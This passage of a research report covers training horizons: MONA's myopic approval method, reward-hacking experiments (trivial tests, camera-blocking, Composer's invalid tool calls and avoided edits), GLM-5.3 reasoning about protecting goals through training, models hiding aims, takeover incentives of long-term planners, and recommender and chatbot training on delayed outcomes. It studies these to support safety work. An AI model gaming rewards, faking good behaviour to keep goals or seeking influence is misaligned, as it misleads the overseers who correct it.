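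Some current models reason about the effects of their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that they and their colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, noticed this in transcripts from standard behavioral evaluations. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning.

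The transcripts come from evaluations of the finished model, so they don't show that this reasoning changed any update during training. In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and the transcripts don't show it giving up reward to gain influence.

The same reasoning could protect other goals, though. A model that wanted to keep a goal its developers would reject could behave well throughout training and act on the goal afterward. Good behavior earns full reward in every episode, so training at γ = 0 would reinforce both the behavior and the reasoning behind it. This is the only route here that the scarcity of selection events doesn't affect, because the model would need only a goal it wanted to protect and the ability to reason this way. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to look for such reasoning in transcripts from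 training itself, and urge developers who find it to say so publicly.

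## Short horizons chosen for safety

Developers usually shorten horizons to keep training stable, and they have less reason to do so as data accumulates. Some safety researchers want short horizons because an agent that learns from distant consequences can find long plans that exploit flaws in the reward, and people may not notice. More data makes the agent better at finding these plans, so a horizon chosen for safety should stay short even when training with longer horizons becomes stable.

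Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the clearest test of this idea. *MONA* defines *reward hacking* as behavior that earns a high reward in a way the developer would reject if they understood it. A hack can take one step or several, and a multi-step hack includes at least two steps that achieve nothing unless the agent takes both. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, including those that nobody can detect.

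### Foresight from an overseer

In each state s, MONA trains the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the *approval*, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model that imitates people's judgments. Later rewards don't enter the update, so this is training at γ = 0. The approval can still be high for an action whose benefits come later, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

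In the running example, the immediate reward is −0.1. If the overseer foresees the benefit of 1.0 at step 100 and approves accordingly, the credit is +0.9, but it stays at −0.1 if the overseer sees no benefit. MONA can therefore still reinforce slow-payoff behavior, but only if the overseer expects the early sacrifice to be worthwhile.

The formula closely resembles the one-step estimate with a critic (λ = 0). But a critic can learn to value calendar access even if nobody understands why it helps, whereas an overseer has to understand why before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals that expert's value function.

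Another theorem identifies which states and rewards the agent has an incentive to control, meaning those its action can change in a way that raises the training objective. In ordinary training, these include every later state and reward in the episode, while with MONA they include only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a hack for later, though it does gain from making its current action look good to the overseer. The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will behave.

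### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests from a description of the problem. Then it wrote the code, and its score depended on how many of those tests the code passed. A fixed language model also scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The Gemini model could therefore score well by writing correct tests that were trivially easy to pass.

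Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. Let q be the score for the tests, which had a weight of 0.1, and c the score for the code. If γ = 1 and we ignore small penalties, the test-writing step gets a return of 0.1q + c under ordinary training and 0.1q under MONA. Easy tests raise c without lowering q, so they increase this return only under ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing trivial tests, often repeating the same one ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of high-quality ones. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set, and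 solved the sorting problem.

Agents in both groups tried multi-step hacks during training, so lack of exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. MONA also didn't reward good test coverage. Its tests were probably more varied because the model already tended to write them that way, and ordinary training changed this tendency while MONA didn't.

The payoff came one step after the action, and writing easy tests didn't reduce the immediate reward, so the experiment didn't test a long delay or an early sacrifice. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve.

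In another two-step experiment, on loan applications, the developers wanted applicants' nationality excluded from decisions. Ordinary training produced decisions that relied on it, while MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the agents to cooperate, so that whichever agent valued an item more would win it at a low price. The agents tried this and earned more when they did, but they always returned to competitive bidding, as they did with MONA. A horizon long enough to reward a strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it. The researchers suspect that training was too difficult because the episodes were longer and two agents were learning at once.

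### Lengthening the horizon in a gridworld

Longer horizons were easier to study in a small simulated world, a 4×4 grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. The developers want the agent to deliver only one box, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. Each delivery adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

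The researchers varied the optimization horizon M, the number of steps of reward the agent takes into account, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (the whole episode). Rewards beyond M steps are ignored entirely rather than gradually discounted.

Without any approval, simple arithmetic suggests three stages:

- If M is too short to reach the first delivery, no move appears to earn anything, and the agent fails.
- If M covers one delivery but not the longer hack, the agent delivers one box as intended.
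- If M also covers blocking the camera and delivering two boxes, the hack earns 2 instead of 1. The extra steps cost less than 0.50, so the agent hacks.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern, but the changes between stages were gradual because the agent started from different positions. When the researchers added accurate approval, based on a policy that delivers one box, the agent behaved as intended even at a horizon of M = 1. Longer horizons again led to hacking. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

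The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. When the environment was varied so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, the longest safe horizon increased with the number of boxes. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible would have to guess the limit.

A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent takes a path that looks better over two steps but ends in a large loss just beyond the agent's horizon.

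The results also held when the researchers trained a neural network with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from their published data. After ordinary training, the agent had a hacking rate of 91.5% and delivered one box as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always hacked. Training removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that a short horizon can reverse a multi-step strategy as well as prevent one. But the approval in this test favored a different behavior, so the agent had an alternative to learn in place of the hack.

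### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA stopped working when the approval came from simulated outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the task after the agent's first step, then used the score for the resulting decision as the approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but its decisions again came to depend on nationality. It could now earn approval by steering the frozen model toward a high-scoring decision.

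The same thing could happen when a company trains on real outcomes. Suppose it trains the office assistant at γ = 0 but waits until week seven to score each first-week action, and includes the later ratings in the score. An early action that subtracts 0.1 at first and adds 1.0 later gets a credit of +0.9, the same as with γ = 1 and a seven-week episode. The company could truthfully report that it uses the shortest possible horizon, even though its training rewards a payoff weeks away.

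Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the assistant's request for calendar access:

| Basis for the approval | When the request earns approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer would make use of the access |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer can see how the assistant would use it well |
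| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor expects a good result, even if the overseer can't see why |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality | The overseer gets a better result with the access |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The assistant gets a better simulated result |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The real ratings improve |

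The last row is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Even the third row carries some risk, because traders in a prediction market might notice a hack and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the first step of the hack without knowing it.

In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also rule out scoring individual steps by working backward from results. This would exclude many credit-assignment methods that help agents learn from late rewards, such as RUDDER. Those methods aim to give early actions full credit for what they cause, whereas MONA deliberately withholds credit for effects an overseer didn't foresee.

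Avoiding outcomes makes good approval harder to obtain. Heath replaced the gridworld's ideal approval with the difference between two simple classifiers trained on sampled attempts, one predicting the intended behavior and the other predicting hacking. The best run had no hacking but showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to hack, so we can't tell from this run whether imperfect approval is safe.

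### Remaining hacks and lost performance

MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can check a single step more easily than a long plan, and that a single step usually does less damage. This is plausible for small steps, but a step that contains a whole day of work can include a complete plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

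Overseers may also approve of influence-seeking. Gaining calendar access and creating report templates that only the assistant can maintain both look useful in the first week. If overseers judge only usefulness, MONA will reinforce both. To discourage dependence on the assistant, overseers would have to anticipate it and give lower approval to actions that create it.

Another objection is that MONA keeps agents from learning good plans that people can't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback but note that Go has a perfectly specified reward. Where the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that people can't understand could be brilliant, or it could exploit an error in the reward.

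In the programming experiment, MONA scored lower on the training reward but did better on the separate tests. A company without such tests would see only the lower score, and competitors might gain by choosing the method with the higher score.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because they considered those systems too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them. Their advice assumes that developers can detect and correct most hacks before the hacks do serious harm, so the case for MONA grows stronger as developers become less able to do this.

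### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which credits an action only with near-term reward, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent itself cares only about the near term. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but it doesn't have to.

The post describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode may still give up the immediate +1 if it reasons that the agent in the previous episode thinks exactly as it does and so made the same choice. If both press, the current agent gets +1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0.

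Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button after step 1,000 instead reduces an agent's reward by 10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10%, refraining has the higher expected reward. The post warns that a model unsure whether it is in training or in use might reason the same way and hide its aims.

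A commenter on the post replies that policy-gradient training discourages refraining. The previous choice is fixed by the time the agent acts, so pressing always earns 1 more reward than refraining. This training effect occurs only if training includes similar situations, and selection among whole models can undo it. The reply also depends on the agent wanting reward, rather than another goal that it protects by behaving well in training.

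Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that MONA can't guarantee that a model won't think about its own future and choose a single action that commits later versions of itself to a plan. MONA doesn't reward such reasoning, but a model that performs well might reason this way anyway.

Longer episodes probably increase the risk that a model will develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because long tasks strengthen planning habits that could contribute to such goals. Carlsmith presents this partly as an intuition, and no experiment described here tests it. Carlsmith also argues that even year-long episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens afterward, and that training penalizes a model for giving up reward within the episode to pursue something later.

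Carlsmith also sees a risk in combining short episodes with far-sighted evaluators, as MONA does in much the same way. If a developer rewards behavior that seems likely to raise a company's profits in three years, the model may learn to pursue those profits for their own sake. The evaluator may also give the same score to a harmless plan and one that makes as much money while hurting other people. Training might then instill a long-term goal that nobody intended, even though every update uses only an immediate score.

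However, Carlsmith argues that people can pursue long-term goals with a system that has none. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars in a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI system for each next step. If the system aims only for immediate approval, and the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, it may provide a plan that works. This is the main argument that MONA's approach can keep AI useful. It depends on people being able to judge the steps and on training producing a system that aims only for approval.

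### A proposed ban on advanced long-term planners

Some researchers want governments to restrict long horizons. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose banning the building of sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen called agents trained by reinforcement learning with long horizons the central example of such agents in current research.

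They argue that an agent that maximizes reward over a long period has an incentive to take control away from people if it can, because people can withhold its reward. Tests may not reveal this danger, because giving a capable agent a real opportunity to escape would be reckless, and a fake opportunity would work only if the agent didn't realize it was fake. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can verify that such agents are safe, and accepts that until then the ban would also block some harmless systems.

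Cohen had earlier helped design an alternative called Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It could model the outside world but would get no extra reward for changing it. However, it couldn't interact with the economy quickly or often.

To enforce the ban, regulators would have to decide which systems plan over the long term, and they couldn't tell from the discount factor alone. A language model trained at γ = 1 may have episodes that last only minutes, while one trained at γ = 0 may receive approval based on results from months later. Regulators would have to examine what the rewards depend on and how the company chooses between versions of a model. MONA is a borderline case because it trains an agent only for immediate approval, but the approval favors actions that serve long-term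 goals.

*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators could then avoid working out a system's training horizon, but the rules might also cover an agent trained with MONA if it acted for long periods without supervision.

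## Recommender systems trained on delayed user outcomes

A recommender system chooses which videos, podcasts or products to show each person. Some safety researchers want to restrict long horizons, but companies that run recommender systems have spent years trying to lengthen theirs. These companies usually care less about a person's next click than about whether that person still uses the service months later. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift across many applications toward judging success over longer periods.

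*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) reports that two earlier systems, published in 2018 and 2019, used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, with one recommendation per step. Their effective horizons were therefore only about 2 and 10 recommendations.

### YouTube: a few hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training a YouTube system to pick candidate videos from millions. The reward reflects what the user does with a video, and a recommendation that nobody clicks earns zero. The return adds up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a visit two days later does not count. According to the paper, the system also discounts later rewards to reduce variance.

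Most of the training data came from older or different recommenders. To correct for this, the method multiplies each update by the probability that the new policy would choose the video, divided by the probability that the old systems would. This ratio can be very large for videos the old systems rarely showed, which makes training noisy, so Chen and colleagues capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

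The cap treats early and late rewards alike, but it reduces credit for unusual actions. If the old systems showed a video 0.01% of the time and the new policy would show it 0.5% of the time, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 50, and capping it at 20 removes 60% of the credit.

An exact correction would also include the ratios for all later recommendations. Chen and colleagues left these out to reduce noise, so the return reflects what the old systems recommended next. An early recommendation gets little credit if it helps only when followed by videos the old systems seldom showed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) includes the ratios for several steps, which should reduce this problem.

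The largest improvement at YouTube came from adjusting the update to account for users seeing several videos at once, which raised viewing time by 0.85%. Both groups in every experiment had the same reward function, so the results don't show what effect a longer horizon would have had.

### Kuaishou: from one visit to the next

In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender for the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou to minimize the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next. They set γ to 1 between requests for videos within a visit and to 0.95 between visits, which gives an effective horizon of 20 visits. If they had discounted by 0.95 at every request, the time until the next visit would have counted for only 8% of its full value at the first request of a 50-request visit.

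People also stay away for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as events in the news. To reduce this noise, the system divides the actual time away by a predicted time and clips the ratio at 3. If the predicted time is one day, an absence of three days counts the same as an absence of thirty, which understates the harm when someone leaves for good. If the prediction uses what the user watched during the visit, dividing by it also removes some of the credit for a good visit, much as an action-dependent baseline would.

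Cai and colleagues tested a longer horizon in a simulator built from the app's records. With a basic version of the method, raising the discount factor between visits from 0 to 0.9 shortened users' average time away from 2.001 to 1.961 days, or 2%. Adding their techniques for handling noise, delay and differences between users had a larger effect, shortening it by a further 3.5%, to 1.892 days.

In live use, people opened the app 0.45% more often with the full system than with an older method that searches for good ranking settings. The gain took about 100 days to level off. The two methods differed in more than their horizons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon.

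### Spotify: sixty days

Maystre and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at Spotify. Two recommenders used the same estimate of how likely a user was to try a new podcast. One chose the podcast with the highest probability, p. The other chose the one with the highest value of

p × (1 + s)

where s is the number of days, out of the following 59, on which the user would be expected to listen to that podcast again. Every day counts equally, with no discounting.

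Suppose a user has a 30% chance of trying one podcast and would then return to it on 2 days, which gives it a score of 0.9. The user has a 15% chance of trying another and would then return to it on 9 days, which gives it a score of 1.5. The first recommender picks the podcast the user is more likely to try, while the second picks the one more likely to become a habit.

The estimate s works like a critic for a single podcast. Spotify trained it on people who had discovered each podcast more than 60 days earlier, so the system could use it immediately for new recommendations. To limit noise, it counts only later listening to the same podcast. The alternative is to measure one recommendation's effect on everything a user does for months, which Maystre and colleagues compare to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In illustrative experiments, their approach needed up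 to 120,000 times less data than a generic method.

In the first live test, each user saw one recommended podcast on the home screen. Among the 63% of users whose recommendation could depend on the method, the long-term recommender led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes spent on the recommended podcast over 60 days. The change in horizon caused this slow-payoff behavior.

The effect on total listening was much smaller. In a nine-week test with a whole row of recommendations, the long-term recommender raised podcast listening across the app by 1.7% in week eight. The benefit built up over several weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it.

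No listener has a 60-day history with a new podcast yet, so McDonald and colleagues treat the first days of listening as partial evidence about the full 60 days and update their estimate as more days pass.

### Rewarding early signals

Waiting for the outcome is often impractical. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million occasional users of a large Google platform, and only 2.3% became frequent users within five months. In a longer analysis, users who made this change took a median of 14 weeks. The effect of a single recommendation is hard to detect when the outcome is this rare and delayed.

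Developers therefore usually reward earlier behavior that predicts the late outcome. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. They collect old records that are long enough to include the outcome. Google used 20 weeks.
2. They list early behaviors that might predict it, such as watching a wider range of topics or returning to the home page sooner.
3. They fit a model to find which behaviors predict the outcome, comparing users who were about equally active to begin with.
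4. They add the best predictors to the reward.
5. They run an A/B test to check whether the late outcome improves too.

Statisticians call such a predictor a *surrogate*. *The Surrogate Index* (Chetty, Athey and colleagues, 2019) combines several surrogates to estimate effects that may take decades to appear, such as those of early childhood programs on adult earnings.

Google's team chose two surrogates. One was the entropy of the topics a user had watched over two weeks, which is higher when viewing is spread over more topics and more evenly. The system multiplies the reward for a video by exp(5ΔD), where ΔD is the change in entropy, so a video that raises entropy by 0.02 earns about 10.5% more. The other was whether the user soon returned to the home page and watched something there for long enough, in which case the system multiplies the reward by 11. In live tests, both surrogates increased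 measures of how often people visited.

A surrogate lets a late payoff affect training through a short window, much as a critic's prediction does. But another action might reduce reward by the same amount as the action in the running example and change the surrogate in the same way, without improving the late outcome. Training would reinforce both actions equally, even though the second action's true value is −0.1.

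The predictions behind these rewards can be weak. Google's model ranked a user who became frequent above one who didn't about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users with similar initial activity, this fell to between 57% and 63%. Behavior that predicts an outcome well may also not cause it. People with more free time watch more this week and are more likely to return next month, so viewing could predict return even if showing people more videos had no effect on whether they return.

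*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest ran into this problem when it looked for surrogates. Several signs of broad browsing seemed to predict more frequent use, but they predicted less frequent use once the team adjusted for how much content each user had seen and for the user's recent habits. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth remained good predictors.

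Pinterest rewards a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, discounting later ones. It also penalizes items that users open and quickly abandon. The company uses these rewards in its home feed, search results and notifications. It built the method to improve long-term retention, but the main reward counts only actions within the session.

### When a longer view changes the decision

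Delayed outcomes can change a product without any reinforcement learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how Google's search ads affect users' later willingness to click on ads. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. This change is hard to measure because it is much smaller than the immediate effect of showing more ads, which varies with the season and other updates.

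One experimental design compares two groups of users who see the same ads on the same day. One group has had the new ad settings for weeks. The other is a new random sample each day of users who normally have the old settings. Any difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw earlier. A company could use the same design to measure how much an assistant benefits from users' accumulated reliance on it, by comparing regular customers with customers who try it for one day.

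Each study took about three months, so Google had few results to learn from. The team used them to build a simple model that predicts long-term effects from ad quality, which can be measured right away. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) identifies ad relevance and the quality of the linked pages as the main causes of these effects. Google changed how it ranks ads and, over two years, cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half. The paper reports that this benefited both users and the business, although short tests might have favored showing more ads.

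Changes to online platforms seem to have opposite effects in the short and long run only rarely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought such reversals were rare. Companies typically run tests for three days to three months and extrapolate from the results to the outcomes they care about. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

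The action in the running example would cause one of these reversals, since it lowers reward at first and raises it later. If few product changes cause such reversals, companies have less reason to use long horizons. However, few platforms have run enough long tests to know how often reversals happen over a year or more.

The known cases in which a short-term effect later reversed often involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off its filters against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube showed fewer trashy or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

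In these cases, a short horizon would have favored exploiting users' attention, while a longer one favored showing fewer ads or less clickbait. Like influence-seeking, this restraint pays off slowly, so shortening the horizon to suppress influence-seeking can also suppress behavior that benefits users.

### How far horizons lengthened, and what it gained

Recommenders' horizons have grown from a few clicks to 60 days at Spotify and, by using surrogates, to about five months at Google. But newer systems don't always use longer windows. Kuaishou's *SWIM* (2026) learns from behavior within a session. *AIGQ* (2026), which suggests search queries on the shopping site Taobao, updates its model daily using click-based rewards. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains a Pinterest recommender to predict revisits on the same day or within a week.

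All of these systems improved a later outcome in live tests:

| System | Behavior that training rewarded or predicted | Later outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (Kuaishou) | Time away, over about 20 visits | Daily users | +0.2% |
| Maystre and colleagues (Spotify) | Listening over 60 days | Podcast listening in week eight | +1.7% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Pinterest) | Revisits within a day or a week | Active users | +0.1% |
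| *SWIM* (Kuaishou) | Behavior within a session | Seven-day retention | +0.048% |
| *AIGQ* (Taobao) | Clicks | Seven-day retention | +3.73% |

Only the Spotify result isolates the effect of a longer horizon. The largest gain in the table came from *AIGQ*, which used short-term rewards, but it also replaced the whole method of suggesting queries, so its rewards may have had little to do with the gain. Better recommendations can bring people back even if the system was never trained on return visits.

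These percentages are small partly because each test changed one part of a mature product. They can still be worth a lot of money. Kuaishou now has more than 400 million daily users, so a 0.2% increase would add about 800,000 daily users.

### Differences from general-purpose agents

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that companies may face a similar problem with chatbots when they change a model or its instructions. Recommenders are an imperfect guide to chatbots, though, because they can do much less. YouTube's system can only choose from a list of millions of videos. Kuaishou's agent sets eight numbers that determine how much weight the app gives to predicted likes, viewing time and other responses. Neither can request access to a calendar or create files that only it can maintain. These systems show that training can reinforce actions with late payoffs, but not whether an agent with more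 freedom would discover elaborate ways of gaining influence.

Recommenders also have unusually good data. Kuaishou's users spend more than two hours a day in the app on average, and the company automatically records when they leave and return. But Chen and colleagues describe YouTube's data as extremely sparse, because each user sees only a tiny fraction of the available videos. An office assistant has fewer customers, and a rating in week seven may be a poor measure of the quality of the work.

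Spotify could also easily link a later outcome to an earlier action, because both involved the same podcast. An assistant's early work, by contrast, might improve dozens of later tasks that have no shared label to connect them to it.

An assistant may be easier to train over a long horizon than a recommender system in one respect. At Spotify, separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimizes its own part for immediate results. Maystre and colleagues name coordination between such teams as one of the main obstacles to long-term training. A company with one assistant that handles most of a customer's work could assign credit across all of that work without first getting several teams to agree on a goal.

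## Language-model products trained on user outcomes

Companies that sell language models have begun to train them on how users respond, as recommender companies have done for years. Nearly all the user responses that the language-model companies have described so far arrive within minutes or hours of the model's output.

Most reinforcement learning for these products still takes place before release. According to *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the dominant method for coding agents is to let the model work in a sandbox, an isolated practice computer, until tests or graders approve the result. The reward comes from those checks, so an update can't reflect whether the code was still useful to its owner a month later.

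### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is the company's own model for running that agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions:

1. The company releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens of interactions with it.
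2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system updates the model's weights.
4. The company tests the new version for regressions and, if it finds none, releases it.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, meaning the conversations come from the model being updated or a nearly identical one. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say they need large batches to see progress.

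In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first measure is the closest to a delayed outcome, although Cursor doesn't say how long an edit had to survive. Rewarding survival over several months would favor good code, but also code that is hard to remove because other parts of the program depend on it.

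Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A window of that length excludes any payoff that arrives later. In the office example, the good ratings come six weeks after the early work. In that time, a company on Cursor's schedule could release about 200 new versions.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, and in both the model had learned to avoid a penalty. In one, the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This is a form of censoring, because the model's own action removed its failures from the training data. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

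In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward before Composer was avoiding edits much of the time.

A short feedback window leaves a similar gap. If a quick fix pleases the user today but breaks something next week, the penalty falls outside the window.

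Two engineers explain another disadvantage of training on live users in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, says a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, whereas a live user provides only one. GRPO needs several attempts to calculate its baseline, so live training must get a baseline another way, such as from a critic. Failed experiments also inconvenience customers.

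Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, adds that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one. Cursor first teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation. Dzhulgakov describes live training as a final improvement on top of earlier training.

### Learning from the next message

Two research systems from 2026 also learn from ordinary use, but neither tests a long delay. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant on whatever follows each of its responses, such as a user's reply or the output of a tool. A second model uses this evidence to score the response +1, 0 or −1. For example, a user who has to ask again is probably dissatisfied. If the reply contains a correction, the second model turns it into a hint, and training moves the assistant toward what it would have written with that hint.

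Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three shared one model, it learned their preferences in an average of about 10 sessions, compared with 15 when each had a separate model. The users could tell from a single response whether the assistant had met their preferences, so the test had no slow payoffs.

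In the office example, the reward for offering to take over the calendar would come from the customer's next message under this method. A customer who found the offer helpful would reinforce it immediately, but one who found it intrusive would discourage it, even if the access later proved valuable.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use no reward. Their model reads records of its earlier attempts and writes down general lessons. They then train it to behave without the lessons in its prompt as it would with them. The improved model collects new records, and the process repeats.

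This method has no discount factor or advantage window, so a lesson can connect any two events in a record if the model identifies the connection. If one record covered the customer's first seven weeks, the model might infer that early access to the calendar was worthwhile, and training would then reinforce asking for it. Dong and colleagues tested the method only on two puzzle games that lasted at most five turns, so we don't know how well it would identify causes over weeks. They also found that it matters whether the lessons come from the model being trained, which is a reason not to rely on records from much older versions.

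### Meta's substitute for retention

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with real users, in which Meta trained a Llama model to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher.

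Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The team therefore trained a reward model to predict hearts and used its predictions, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In an A/B test, the version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts.

The link to retention is weak, however. A 28% increase in hearts from a base of 0.1% adds 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused retention at the rate the correlation suggests, this would raise users' odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report the change in hearts but not whether more people came back.

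Training on hearts, which Meta had chosen as a sign that people would return, also taught the model to end conversations. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

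Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer chatbot might build attachment over months even though each reward depends on a single message. A short horizon wouldn't prevent this, because the messages that build attachment would be rewarded immediately.

Han and colleagues say that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, but they name retention, engagement and trust as future targets. Developers don't have to disclose how they use such signals, so their unpublished work may be further along than these publications suggest.

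### Reasons to lengthen the horizon

Companies value retention and revenue more than a heart reaction or a polite reply. OpenAI already tracks whether ChatGPT users return over days, weeks and months, and a company that measures an outcome has a reason to try training on it.

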